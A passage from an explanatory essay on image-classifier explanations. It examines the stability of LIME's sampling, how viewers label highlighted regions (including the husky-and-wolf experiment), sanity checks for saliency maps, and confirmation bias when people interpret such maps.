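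(k + 1) × C(k, i) / 2ᵏ

where k is the number of regions, i is the number kept, and C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i regions from k. This makes a sample count less if ordinary LIME would rarely have drawn it.

A comparison of ordinary LIME with stratified sampling used 150 ImageNet photographs, with 50 to 200 regions, 1,000 samples and ten runs per setting. With stratified sampling, the classifier's outputs covered more of the range between zero and the original probability, the region weights differed more from each other, and R-squared was higher on average. In the hyena photograph, the same spot stood out regardless of the number of regions. The two methods gave similar explanations where ordinary LIME already had a good range of outputs.

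None of these measures shows whether two runs agree, and the correction makes agreement less likely. With 60 regions, it multiplies the weight of a sample that keeps 30 of them by about 6, and the weight of a sample that keeps 54 by about 3 billionths, so the added images close to the original contribute almost nothing to the fit. The 1,000 samples then give only about as much precision as 230 equally weighted ones, which roughly doubles the standard error if the residuals are of similar size across samples.

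With 200 regions they are worth about 125, fewer than the coefficients the surrogate has to fit. A regression with so little data can match it closely by chance and produce widely differing weights, so noise may account for some of the improvement in both measures. Noise probably doesn't explain the hyena, since each of those maps averaged ten runs. Rashid and colleagues mention another formulation that would give equal importance to every number of kept regions, but they didn't test it. It would use the images close to the original and estimate something different from what LIME estimates.

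### GLIME's faster convergence

Tan and colleagues ran each method on 100 ImageNet photographs with ten random seeds. A seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator, so runs with different seeds draw different masks. They measured agreement as the Jaccard index of the top 20 regions, averaged over pairs of runs. LIME's index stayed at about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples, which means two runs typically shared 11 or 12 of their 20 regions. In one example it was below 0.4 with 16,384 samples. GLIME-Binomial and GLIME-Gauss, which adds random noise to the image, produced stable explanations with 200 to 400 samples.

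The figure of 0.4 exaggerates the instability of the default software. It comes from their combination of L2 distance with a width of 0.25, which gives nearly every sample a weight close to zero. Giving all samples equal weight made LIME clearly more stable at that width but made little difference at widths of 1 and 5. Their results at width 5 are a better guide to the software, because a half-hidden image with 40 regions gets a weight of 0.45 there and 0.50 under the software's defaults. LIME converged faster at the larger widths, though GLIME-Binomial still needed fewer samples for the same stability.

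GLIME-Binomial's success at a width of 0.25 is also less impressive than it looks, because its formula almost never hides a region at that width. With 60 regions and 400 samples, more than 99% of runs would hide no region in any sample, and the surrogate would then give every region the same weight. If the experiment followed the formula, the runs agreed because they contained no information about the regions.

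This objection doesn't apply to GLIME-Gauss, whose samples do differ. Its weights are steadier than LIME's, but they measure the classifier's response to noise rather than the effect of hiding a region, so a user who switches to it for stability also changes what the explanation measures.

### Priors

BayLIME, a Bayesian version of LIME, lets the user state a belief about the region weights before LIME draws any samples. This belief, called a prior, could come from an earlier explanation or from another method. BayLIME then combines the prior with the samples, giving more influence to whichever is more certain.

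Suppose the prior for a region's weight is 0.10 and the samples give 0.03 with a standard error of 0.013. If the prior is as certain as the samples, the combined estimate is their average, 0.065. The variation between runs falls by half, to about 0.006. Without the prior, that reduction would take four times as many samples. If 0.10 was a good guess, this is an improvement. But if the true weight is 0.03, repeated runs will agree closely on an estimate more than twice as large.

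The ridge penalty in ordinary LIME already acts mathematically like a prior belief that every weight is zero. It has little influence with 1,000 samples and the default kernel, but a much stronger penalty would make LIME's weights very stable by holding them all near zero.

### Removing the randomness

MindfulLIME, the method that Rahimiaghdam and Alemdar tested on the chest X-rays, replaces random masks with a fixed search. It treats the regions as a network of connected neighbours. It first hides each region on its own and keeps the sample for the surrogate if the class probability stays above a threshold. It then hides neighbouring regions together, in two, three or four levels of search, and applies the same threshold. The threshold for each disease, such as 0.79 for a collapsed lung, is the average probability that the classifier gave to a small set of correctly recognised cases.

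Rahimiaghdam and Alemdar report 100% stability, which is expected because their algorithm makes no random choices and so gives the same output for the same input. The figure doesn't match the measure they describe, which is the average overlap between the explanation and the boxes radiologists drew. A score of 100% on that measure would mean that every explanation coincided with the boxes, and their localisation results show that this wasn't so. The test also repeated the same X-rays, so it doesn't show how stable the explanations are when an X-ray is slightly altered.

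MindfulLIME's highlighted regions were closer to the radiologists' boxes than LIME's in every setting, on a score that compares how the regions and boxes are spread over the image. This favours MindfulLIME if the classifier used the same signs as the radiologists. With two levels of search, MindfulLIME used fewer samples than LIME's default of 1,000 (between 173 and 834 on average, depending on the number of regions), but it was slower than LIME. With four levels, it used between 1,183 and 17,836 samples.

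| Average seconds per explanation | 49 regions | 66 regions | 158 regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, 1,000 samples | 11.6 | 12.0 | 13.8 |
| LIME, 4,000 samples | 46.2 | 47.7 | 54.9 |
| MindfulLIME, 2 levels | 14.5 | 21.7 | 69.4 |
| MindfulLIME, 4 levels | 91.7 | 258.0 | 1,763.0 |

Rahimiaghdam and Alemdar use the threshold to discard unrealistic images, on the theory that the classifier is less confident about them. But confidence also falls when LIME hides the evidence. Suppose the classifier gives an X-ray a probability of 0.85 for a collapsed lung, and hiding the region that shows the collapse lowers it to 0.60. As they describe the algorithm, it discards that sample and excludes the region from the rest of the search. The surrogate is then never fitted to an image without that region, so it can't learn that the region matters. The explanation will be the same in every run, but it will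 always omit the decisive region.

### Fixing the random seed

A much easier way to make LIME repeat itself is to set the random seed, so that it draws the same masks and produces the same picture every time. This does not reduce the sampling error. In the example with weights of 0.03 and 0.02, about 29% of seeds put the two regions in the wrong order, and a user who picks one of them will see the wrong order in every run.

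Fixing the seed is still good practice because it lets others reproduce a published figure. It also helps users compare two classes, since some of the random error may cancel when they subtract one set of weights from another computed with the same masks. But a reproducible figure might still highlight different regions with another seed. Readers can only judge this if the researcher reports several seeds, or at least the standard errors. Without that information, they also can't rule out that the researcher tried a few seeds and published the most convincing picture.

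### When the image changes slightly

Fixing the seed also helps in studying the other kind of instability, which is how much the explanation changes when the image changes slightly. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measure this by dividing the size of the change in the explanation by the size of the change in the input, and finding the largest ratio among inputs close to the original.

For LIME, this ratio mixes the two kinds of instability unless the masks stay the same. If each explanation uses new masks, the weights differ by chance even when the two images are identical. As the altered image gets closer to the original, the denominator shrinks towards zero while the random difference in the numerator stays the same size, so the ratio can become enormous even for a classifier that treats both images alike. Researchers who don't fix the masks should at least run LIME several times on the original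 image and check whether the altered image's explanation differs from those explanations more than they differ from one another.

If the regions and masks are fixed, LIME's weights can't change much more than the classifier's outputs on the perturbed images do. Suppose a slight brightening changes the output by at most 0.05 on every perturbed image. With equally weighted samples, a region's weight is the difference between two averages that each move by at most 0.05, so the weight moves by at most 0.10. The outputs for these partly hidden images may change a great deal even when the probability for the full photograph only moves from 0.90 to 0.89.

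LIME's explanation of an altered image can differ more from the original's when the region borders also change. If quickshift divides a brightened copy differently, LIME assigns weights to different regions, and the weights of corresponding areas can change sharply even though the classifier's behaviour hasn't. A researcher can separate the effect of the new borders from that of the brightening by explaining the brightened copy twice, once with new regions and once with the original's borders.

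A change in the explanation can be correct, though. If the classifier relies on the wolf's head in one photograph and on the snow in a slightly darker copy, a faithful explanation has to change, because otherwise it would hide the classifier's instability.

### Stable and still wrong

Stability can show that a result isn't an accident of sampling, but not that it is correct. A method that always highlighted the centre of the photograph would have a perfect Jaccard index for any classifier and any seed, but it would be useless because it ignores the classifier.

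LIME can be wrong even without sampling error. The patch of blue sky that hardly changes when LIME hides it gets a weight near zero in every run. The weakness that Amoukou and Brunel report, crediting features that had no influence on the prediction, remains even when the calculations are exact and the features are independent. In the earlier bird example, more samples only bring the irrelevant branch's weight closer to 0.5.

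## Who decides what a highlighted region stands for?

The viewer decides what a highlighted region represents. LIME doesn't label the regions, even when its explanation is faithful and comes out the same in every run. Suppose it highlights a patch of snow in a photograph of a wolf. In the surrogate, that patch is one entry in the mask, and the viewer supplies the word "snow". Choosing that word is subjective labelling, and LIME provides nothing to check the choice against.

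The choice matters because hiding a region removes everything in it at once. The patch is snow, but it is also bright, bluish white, nearly smooth, at the bottom of the picture and under the animal's feet. The classifier could be responding to any of these properties, and the region might get the same weight. Hryniewska and colleagues make this criticism of all methods that alter parts of an image. Such methods measure the importance of a location, and a user can't tell from the result whether colour, shape, position or brightness was responsible. The relation between two parts may matter too. LIME alone doesn't distinguish the presence of two parts from the way they are arranged, so a method called LIME-Aleph adds logical rules to it.

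The fill used to hide a region can slightly narrow down what the region stands for. The default fill keeps the region's average brightness but removes its texture, so a large weight suggests that the classifier is responding to texture rather than brightness. A grey fill removes both, so a large weight could reflect either.

This is less of a problem with text, because a highlighted word doesn't need a separate label. In one experiment in the 2016 paper, people recruited online read LIME's explanations of the newsgroup classifier and marked words they thought should be deleted before retraining. They could disagree about whether "Posting" belonged in the classifier without having to decide what the highlight stood for. Ribeiro and colleagues report that of 200 words selected on average, at least half of the users had picked 174, and all of them had picked 68.

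### The husky and wolf experiment

The same paper contains the best-known test of what people conclude from LIME's image explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They hand-picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did, then fitted a logistic regression to the output of an early layer of the Inception network. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

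The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten of the classifier's predictions without explanations. Eight were correct. In the other two, the classifier mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same ten photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions again. Three independent evaluators read the written answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned "snow, background, or equivalent" as a feature the classifier might be using.

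| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Of the 15 students who hadn't mentioned snow or background at first, at least 13 did so the second time, far more than chance would produce even in a group this small. The fall in trust is less certain because the paper gives only the totals. If seven students lost trust and nobody gained it, the probability of a change that lopsided occurring by chance is about 1.6%. If all ten lost it and three others gained it, the probability is about 9%.

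After seeing the explanations, nearly all the students thought the background was involved, and fewer of them trusted the classifier. That is useful to anyone deciding whether to deploy it, because a wolf detector that doesn't use the wolf's appearance is a bad detector, whatever it responds to instead.

The experiment had no control group, so it is harder to tell how much of the change LIME caused. The photographs alone contained strong clues. Snow matched the classifier's answer in all ten, while the animal matched it in only eight, and 12 students had spotted the pattern unaided. Some of the others might have spotted it on a second look, particularly after hearing the same questions twice. The researchers could have measured this effect by having a group look twice at the plain photographs. They could also have shown another group explanations from a different method, to test whether LIME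 did better than any picture that drew attention to the background. The researchers had also planted the cue and knew what a correct answer looked like, whereas a developer examining an ordinary classifier doesn't know whether there is a cue to find.

The experiment also can't show which label was right, because the evaluators accepted several. They would have counted both "snow" and "the pale ground" as correct, though the two answers imply different predictions for a husky on a white beach. The paper's description of the cue as snow or a light background at the bottom of the image doesn't identify a single label either.

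Some evidence favours the second description, although most people remember the word "snow" from the experiment. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) examined two networks of the Inception family and found that simple properties such as colour were easy to detect in the output of every layer, while objects became easier to detect in later layers. The husky classifier used an early layer, so it had ready access to light and dark areas and probably much less to anything as specific as snow.

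### Do people choose the same words?

If a region had one obvious name, different viewers would agree on it. Recent studies have measured this agreement, but for kinds of explanation other than LIME's.

In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) asked 58 people about visual concepts that three methods had extracted from an image classifier. The methods (ConEx itself and the older ACE and MCD) break a class down into parts or attributes and illustrate each with ten examples. Participants said whether they could recognise each concept and described the ones they recognised in one or two words. The researchers turned these words into GloVe vectors, lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar contexts, and measured how alike the descriptions were. A score of 1 would mean that the vectors point in the same direction, as they do for identical words.

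| Method | Concepts people recognised | Similarity of descriptions, same concept | Similarity of descriptions, different concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 50% | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| MCD | 62% | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| ConEx | 70% | 0.52 | 0.28 |

With ACE and MCD, two people describing the same concept used words hardly more alike than two people describing different concepts of the same class. ConEx did better, but its own developers ran the test. The similarity scores cover only concepts that participants said they recognised, which understates the disagreement, but word vectors treat synonyms as less than identical, which overstates it. The participants could also compare ten examples of each concept, whereas a viewer of a single LIME picture has only one.

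People also tend to name some features and leave out others. *When concept-based XAI is imprecise (2025)* examined the labels people gave to the concepts in explanations of images with people near railway tracks. Participants consistently mentioned the person's relation to the tracks. Some regularly added what the person was doing, while others almost never did and wrote only labels such as "person on tracks". Almost all left out surface features unless those features defined the concept, and even then some wrote only "person" or "man". If people label photographs of animals in the same way, a viewer will be much more likely to say "snow" than "a pale area with little texture", although an image classifier may well respond to the pale area.

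*Exploratory Unstructured Data Analysis* (2026) reports the same mixture of common and private choices among 20 people who organised a collection of photographs. Fifteen of them used the concept "male" and 14 used "female", but when they arranged the photographs on a touch table, 50 of the 111 concepts (45%) came from only one person each. Concepts such as "healthcare" and "farm" were common even though participants were told to describe what was visible and disregard the professional setting. The study used whole photographs. A highlighted region contains less to name, but it also gives people less context for choosing a name.

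Viewers can agree much more when they are told what to look for and only have to judge whether the map marks it. *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026) had people rank saliency methods by how well each marked a given target in a painting. Their rankings agreed with a Kendall's W of 0.71 for the snake in Franz von Stuck's *Adam and Eve* and 0.62 for the left foot in Ingres's *Oedipus and the Sphinx*, where 0 is no agreement and 1 is complete agreement. Even with a named target, judging the map is hard when the target is vaguer. In the evaluation of *LLEXICORP* (2025), which pairs descriptions of concepts with maps of where they occur, participants accepted the highlighted area in only 61% of cases and were often unsure whether the map showed the described concept at all.

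### Readings that nobody tested

Even if everyone agreed that a region stood for "snow", they could all be wrong about the classifier. Researchers who publish saliency maps face the same problem, and *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined how those in deep reinforcement learning had dealt with it. In that field, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards, often in video games, where the saliency maps cover the game screen.

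A survey of 90 papers found 46 claims about agents that rested on saliency maps, spread across 11 of the papers. All 46 treated the marked areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 (87%) also proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour. Only three came with further evidence, and for one of them that evidence was more saliency maps from more runs of the game.

Atrey and colleagues criticise many of these readings as subjective, because the researchers, guided by their expectations, supplied concepts such as "aiming" that are not in the maps. They also found claims that no experiment could refute, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver on the screen but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Nobody has said how that agent would behave differently from one that understood the diver correctly and shot it anyway.

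Their remedy is to write each claim in a fixed form before testing it:

{objects} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation}, resulting in {behaviour}

They tried this on two games, using versions that let them change the game state directly. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. A popular claim was that agents learn to aim at a tunnel through the bricks, and the maps did show high saliency there. The researchers reasoned that if the agent had learned to identify tunnels, the tunnel should stay just as salient when the wall moved sideways. Instead, its saliency fell when they moved the bricks left and rose when they moved them right. Mirroring the whole scene, including the ball and paddle, didn't preserve the pattern either.

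The other game was Amidar, in which the player covers a maze of paths while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues tried freezing the score, counting it down, resetting it at intervals and replacing it with random numbers. The agent played worse to different degrees, so the score evidently affected it. But the score's saliency followed a similar pattern throughout and hardly correlated with the loss of reward. They also tested the impression that enemies become more salient as they approach. In 1,000 frames they found no consistent relation between distance and saliency, and moving the enemies closer or farther away had almost no effect.

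None of this involved LIME, although one of the map types works similarly, by blurring one area at a time. The Breakout test is also indirect, because it compares one saliency map with another, and a change in the map doesn't prove that the agent stopped aiming at tunnels. Recording where the agent sent the ball would have been more direct. This kind of check is easier with an image classifier, because the class probability is the behaviour being tested.

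### Confident and wrong

The readers in an experiment by Kim and colleagues had an easier task, since the researchers supplied the labels. The researchers trained networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in photographs with a one-word caption at the bottom. In one training set the caption always matched the photograph, and in others they replaced some or all of the captions with random ones. A network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both. To find out which, the researchers removed the captions and checked whether accuracy fell.

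They then showed saliency maps to 50 people recruited online. The maps came from integrated gradients and from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. In each of six tasks, a participant looked at four photographs with their maps, rated the importance of the picture and of the caption from 1 to 10, and rated their own confidence from 1 to 5.

Participants correctly identified whether the picture or the caption was more important only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were highly confident in about the same share of their wrong answers as their right ones. For cabs, the networks relied more on the picture, but participants rated the caption higher for one network and saw no difference for the other. Whenever one saliency method led people to the right answer, the other didn't.

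LIME wasn't among the methods here either, and a LIME display that marks only five regions could be easier to read, though not necessarily correct. Still, the picture and the caption were mostly in separate parts of the image, so a good map could in principle have distinguished them. No map of locations can separate snow from brightness, because both occupy the same pixels.

### How to test a label

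A viewer who thinks the classifier responds to snow can test this by stating the label in advance, changing only the property it names, and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Replacing the snow with grass doesn't separate "snow" from "brightness", because grass is also darker, so both labels predict a lower "wolf" score. A useful test needs images for which the two labels predict different results. Suppose the wolf photograph scores 0.90 for "wolf", and the viewer makes three edited versions. The outputs in the last column are invented for illustration.

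| Ground in the photograph | "Snow" predicts | "Brightness" predicts | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, unchanged | high | high | 0.90 |
| Snow, as dark as grass | high | low | 0.35 |
| White sand, as bright as the snow | low | high | 0.80 |
| Grass | low | low | 0.20 |

The average output is 0.85 with bright ground and 0.275 with dark ground, a difference of 0.575. Adding snow raises the average from 0.50 to 0.625, a difference of 0.125. In this example, brightness affects the output much more than snow does, but a user who had tried only grass would still have read the region as "snow". The user should decide beforehand how large a change counts, since almost any edit moves the output a little.

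The edits are harder to make than they look in the table. Halving every pixel value darkens the snow but also halves the differences between its pixels, which weakens the texture. Subtracting the same amount from every pixel keeps those differences, as long as no value reaches zero. Atrey and colleagues call an edit "fat-hand" if it also changes something it was meant to leave alone. Replacing the snow with white sand is a fat-hand edit because sand has a different grain and tint, so the user should also try other pale surfaces, such as concrete. Darkening the sky by the same amount is a useful control. If the output falls just as far, the classifier is responding to the brightness of the whole photograph, or to the editing.

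Other labels need other edits:

- For texture, the user can replace the snow with an even patch of its mean colour.
- For colour, the user can tint the snow yellow while keeping it equally bright.
- For position, the user can turn the photograph upside down and compare the result with that of an upside-down photograph on grass.
- For a link between the snow and the wolf, the user can remove the wolf and see whether swapping snow for grass still changes the output as much.

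A single photograph isn't enough for any of these tests. The earlier classifier needs either snow or a head, so changing the snow in a photograph that shows both doesn't affect the prediction, even though "snow" correctly labels one of its cues. Covering the head and changing the snow again would reveal that cue, and testing a dozen other photographs might too.

Hryniewska and colleagues' tests on the mole they recoloured with LIMEcraft show that editing an image can reveal how a classifier behaves, but that changing several things at once makes the result hard to interpret. They also enlarged the mole, which lowered the probability of the correct class by only 8.5 points but was enough to make melanoma the top prediction. Removing the hairs from the photograph lowered the probability of the correct class from about 55% to 34% and also made melanoma the top prediction. Since hairs have nothing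 to do with the diagnosis, this is a real finding about the classifier. In their last test, however, they moved the mole, rotated it by 180 degrees and changed the colour of the patient's skin, all at once. The output changed a lot, and they raise the possibility that the model is biased, but the rotation might equally have caused the change. The 20 people who tried the tool disagreed about whether editing images made a model's weaknesses easier to find.

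### Choosing the concept first

Concept-based explanation addresses the labelling problem by starting from a named concept. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review of experiments with saliency maps, concludes that the maps alone are of little use when the location of a highlighted region doesn't reveal which of its features influenced the classifier. It describes combining the maps with concept-based methods as promising.

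The best-known such method is TCAV, which Kim and colleagues introduced in the paper with the caption experiment. To test whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" score, the user collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs. TCAV records how one layer of the network responds to each photograph and fits a linear classifier that separates the two sets of responses. The direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the striped set, is the concept activation vector, v. For each zebra photograph, TCAV then calculates

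S = ∇h · v

where h is the network's score for "zebra" before conversion to a probability, and ∇h is its gradient with respect to the layer's responses. S is positive if a small step towards "striped" raises the score. The final result is the share of zebra photographs with a positive S. Because even a meaningless set of photographs yields some direction, the researchers typically repeat the procedure 500 times with different random photographs, and discard the concept if its results don't differ reliably from 0.5.

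In the caption experiment, these scores closely tracked what each network had learned to use. But TCAV can't replace LIME for a black-box classifier because it needs access to the network's internal layers. People also still choose the concepts, so a user who never thinks of brightness won't test it. And a concept includes whatever its example photographs have in common. When Kim and colleagues built a concept from photographs of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes, the three closest matches were pinstripes. A "snow" concept built from ordinary photographs of snow would likewise include brightness. TCAV users can address this by replacing the random photographs with examples of a rival concept. Comparing snow with white sand, for example, would remove much of what the two share.

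Newer methods use other models to choose the concepts. *ConceptScope* (2025) has GPT-4o name what a group of partly masked images have in common, and compares the result with a second model's description. If both models produce "snow", that is evidence about the images, but the classifier may still be responding to the brightness. ConEx takes a list of attributes from GPT-4o and keeps those that a segmentation model can find in at least 15% of a class's images. It also requires the concepts to overlap sufficiently with the object. Elisha and colleagues suggest that concepts people recognise may help to keep incidental background out of explanations. Excluding background would be a serious fault when explaining the husky and wolf classifier, because the overlap requirement would probably discard snow and leave only parts of the wolf to choose from.

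## Do people see in the highlights what they already expected?

People who expect a wolf classifier to rely on the wolf may dismiss a highlighted patch of snow as noise. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, notice or accept evidence that fits what one already believes. Someone viewing a saliency map may also treat a sensible-looking region, such as the wolf's head, as proof that the classifier works sensibly. A developer checking for faults may stop after finding one plausible fault. Someone comparing explanation methods may favour the one that marks what a person would have marked.

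Overtrust means relying on a machine more than its performance justifies, and it doesn't require any prior belief about the image. An overtrusting viewer accepts an explanation whether it highlights the head or the snow, while a viewer with confirmation bias accepts the head and explains away the snow. The naming problem is also separate from confirmation bias, because someone can call a bright patch "snow" without having expected either snow or brightness.

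Even a mild bias can badly mislead a viewer over several photographs. Suppose a classifier relies on the background, and LIME highlights mostly background in eight photographs and mostly animal in two. Suppose also that each photograph is independent evidence, favouring by four to one the view that the classifier relies on whichever part is mostly highlighted. A viewer who starts out 70% sure that the classifier relies on the animal should end up less than 0.1% sure. If the viewer counts only the two photographs that support that belief, they will end up 97% sure.

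There is little research on this problem for saliency maps. According to *How explainable AI affects human performance*, Bertrand and colleagues collected 53 cognitive biases from publications on explainable AI, but only two of the articles they included were about saliency maps.

### Why a plausible picture is weak evidence

A saliency map can look sensible even when the network behind it has learned nothing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned parameters of a trained Inception v3 network with random numbers, in 17 steps from the output back towards the input. After each step they produced new saliency maps and compared them with the originals. A map that shows what a network has learned should change a great deal.

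Maps from plain gradients and from Grad-CAM changed. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero while tracing the output back through the network, stayed almost the same, and so did maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with Grad-CAM. For integrated gradients, the rank correlation between the old and new maps, with positive and negative values kept apart, fell to zero almost immediately. But the outline of a bird was still visible after several steps, and a viewer could easily have concluded that the network was using the bird.

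In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks could only guess on new images. For a handwritten zero, Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence for the network's answer.

There are at least two reasons why such shapes survive. Integrated gradients multiplies by the difference between the image and the baseline. Where both are black, the result is zero, so the background stays blank and the digit stands out whatever the network has learned. The other reason applies to networks that pass small filters over an image. For a network with a single layer and one 3 × 3 filter, the gradient at a pixel is

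Σ a × w, summed over the 3 × 3 neighbourhood

where w is a weight in the filter, and a is 1 if the unit at that position is active and 0 if it isn't. In an even area, the pattern of active units is the same everywhere, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge the pattern changes, and the gradient changes with it. Outlines can therefore appear even when the filter's weights are random.

Adebayo and colleagues found that an edge detector, which uses no network, produced pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps. They warn that someone who reads such edges as an explanation risks confirmation bias. They didn't test viewers, so their results show how a viewer could go wrong but not how often this happens.

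Their verdict on particular methods is also open to dispute. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the randomisation test's outcome depends on the images. The researchers combined two objects in one image, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. The maps marked the object that determined the label, and they looked different from an untrained network's maps. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test.

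Passing the randomisation test doesn't prove much either. A method that placed highlights by an arbitrary calculation on the network's parameters would also pass, because its maps would change whenever the parameters did. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) therefore goes too far when it takes the low similarity between a new image classifier's maps before and after randomisation as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees.

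### Would LIME pass?

Adebayo and colleagues cited LIME in 2018 but didn't test it. LIME uses only the classifier's outputs, so its region weights should change when randomisation changes those outputs. The picture may still look sensible, though, because quickshift divides the image into regions before the classifier runs, and a region shaped like an ear keeps that shape even if its weight is noise.

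The default display also highlights five regions even when their weights are only noise. Suppose a photograph has 60 regions, 20 of them on the wolf, and the five highlighted regions are chosen at random. At least one will be on the wolf in 88% of such pictures, and at least three will be in 20%. If the wolf takes up half the regions, at least three will be on it in 50% of the pictures.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) included LIME among 15 methods in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. In one experiment, they produced maps for small pictures of clothing using a network trained on clothing, then for the same pictures using networks trained on other things. They compared the maps by visual similarity, which is 1 for identical maps, and by rank correlation, which measures whether two maps put the parts of the image in the same order of importance.

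| Network compared with the clothing network | LIME, visual similarity | LIME, rank correlation | Guided Backpropagation, visual similarity | Guided Backpropagation, rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on handwritten digits | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Trained on birds and dogs | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| Trained on ImageNet photographs | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

LIME's rankings had little or nothing in common across the networks. This is reassuring because the networks had learned different tasks. But the maps looked partly alike, so a person comparing them by eye would underestimate the difference. Some of the resemblance probably comes from the pictures, which each show a single garment on a plain background.

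The same researchers also tested whether the methods could reveal that a network relied on a bad cue. They trained a network on birds in front of sky and dogs in front of bamboo, and it then classified backgrounds without animals with 97% accuracy. LIME's maps had a similarity of 0.59 to a mask of the whole background, while scores across the 15 methods ranged from 0.06 to 0.70. So LIME can highlight something a viewer didn't expect, but this result leaves open how the viewer responds to it.

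### Expectation can change how important a highlight seems

The most direct measurements of viewers come from studies of text. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 people recruited online 150 sentences from reviews. The shading on each word supposedly showed its importance to a model that judged whether a review was positive or negative. Participants rated the importance of one word per sentence from 1 to 7. The shading was random, so its strength was unrelated to a word's length or emotional tone.

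Across the 7,500 ratings, people still rated short words lower and words with strong positive or negative meanings higher. Schuff and colleagues had expected tone to matter because of belief bias, in which a person's own idea of plausible reasoning influences how they read the explanation. Someone who thinks "great" ought to matter in a review is inclined to believe that it did. The researchers linked the effect of length to visual-perception bias, since a long word covers a larger coloured area. Length also mattered in a second experiment, on checking facts in German, and in a third that used real maps from integrated gradients.

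The experiments didn't involve images, but the same influences could plausibly affect how people read LIME's highlights. Superpixels vary in size as words vary in length, and a wolf's face stands out in a photograph much as "great" does in a review. LIME's default display may leave even more room for bias, because it highlights all five regions equally and viewers have to guess which mattered most.

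### Stopping at the first plausible fault

Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, watched 18 people with machine-learning experience look for faults in an image classifier. Six of them had built at most one computer vision model. In an hour-long session, each took over a classifier of ten bird species, supposedly from a departing intern, and thought aloud while deciding whether it was ready to use. Instead of LIME, the interface offered SmoothGrad saliency maps and lists of features that other people had identified in such maps.

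Balayn and colleagues planted several faults. For example, cacti appeared in every training photograph of a gila woodpecker and in no photograph of another species. Participants found 3.5 faults on average, counting a fault without a suitable remedy as half, and the best participant found seven.

One participant noticed in a few images that the classifier seemed to rely too much on colour. They looked at some other species, took them as confirmation, and stopped without working out which colours and species were affected or looking for other faults. Balayn and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. The diagnosis was partly right, since the classifier did recognise monk parakeets by their green colour alone, but it was vague and incomplete.

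This is the observers' interpretation of one person's behaviour. The researchers didn't record what participants believed beforehand, and someone who was tired or short of time might have stopped at the same point. But they saw related behaviour in other participants. Some glanced at an explanation and accepted it because it seemed to confirm their hypothesis, and some blamed a feature after seeing very few images and never checked further.

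Some participants in the sessions also judged the classifier's reasoning by its results. They assumed that the highlighted features were relevant when the classifier was right and irrelevant when it was wrong. Participants also tended to overlook faults in classes with high accuracy unless the researchers prompted them. Relying on the cactus can be such a fault, since it gives the right answer for every gila woodpecker photographed beside one.

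### Preferring explanations that look human

Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, use the term "explanation confirmation bias". They had 136 people recruited online judge whether an AI system had correctly answered questions about a text. Half the answers were wrong. Different groups saw different explanations. The researchers told everyone that these came from the AI, but some saliency maps showed words that other people had highlighted, and some marked only the answer.

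Neither the human maps nor the answer-only maps could show which words had influenced the language model. Yet participants found the human maps more helpful than the maps computed from the model. When the answer was correct, they also rated the quality of both above that of the integrated gradients maps. Pafla and colleagues suggest that people judge a map by how well it matches their own sense of what is relevant.

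The ratings fit the idea that people see what they already expected, but don't measure it directly, because nobody asked participants beforehand which words they expected to see highlighted. Participants also rated how much each explanation helped them check the answer. A map that points to the right sentence helps them do this even if it has nothing to do with the model. Preferring such a map is an error only if people treat their preference as evidence that the map is faithful to the model.

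Developers of image explanations risk this error when they score a method by how much its highlights overlap with areas that people have outlined, as in the malaria test of segmentation methods. For the husky and wolf classifier, a method that wrongly highlighted the animal would score higher than one that correctly highlighted the snow. *How explainable AI affects human performance*, the review of saliency-map experiments, reports that such scores typically diverge from the results people achieve when using the maps.

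### When prior knowledge helps

Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME for users who can judge an explanation by what they already know, like the doctor in the flu example. A viewer who didn't know how to recognize a wolf would have no reason to object to an explanation that highlights snow.

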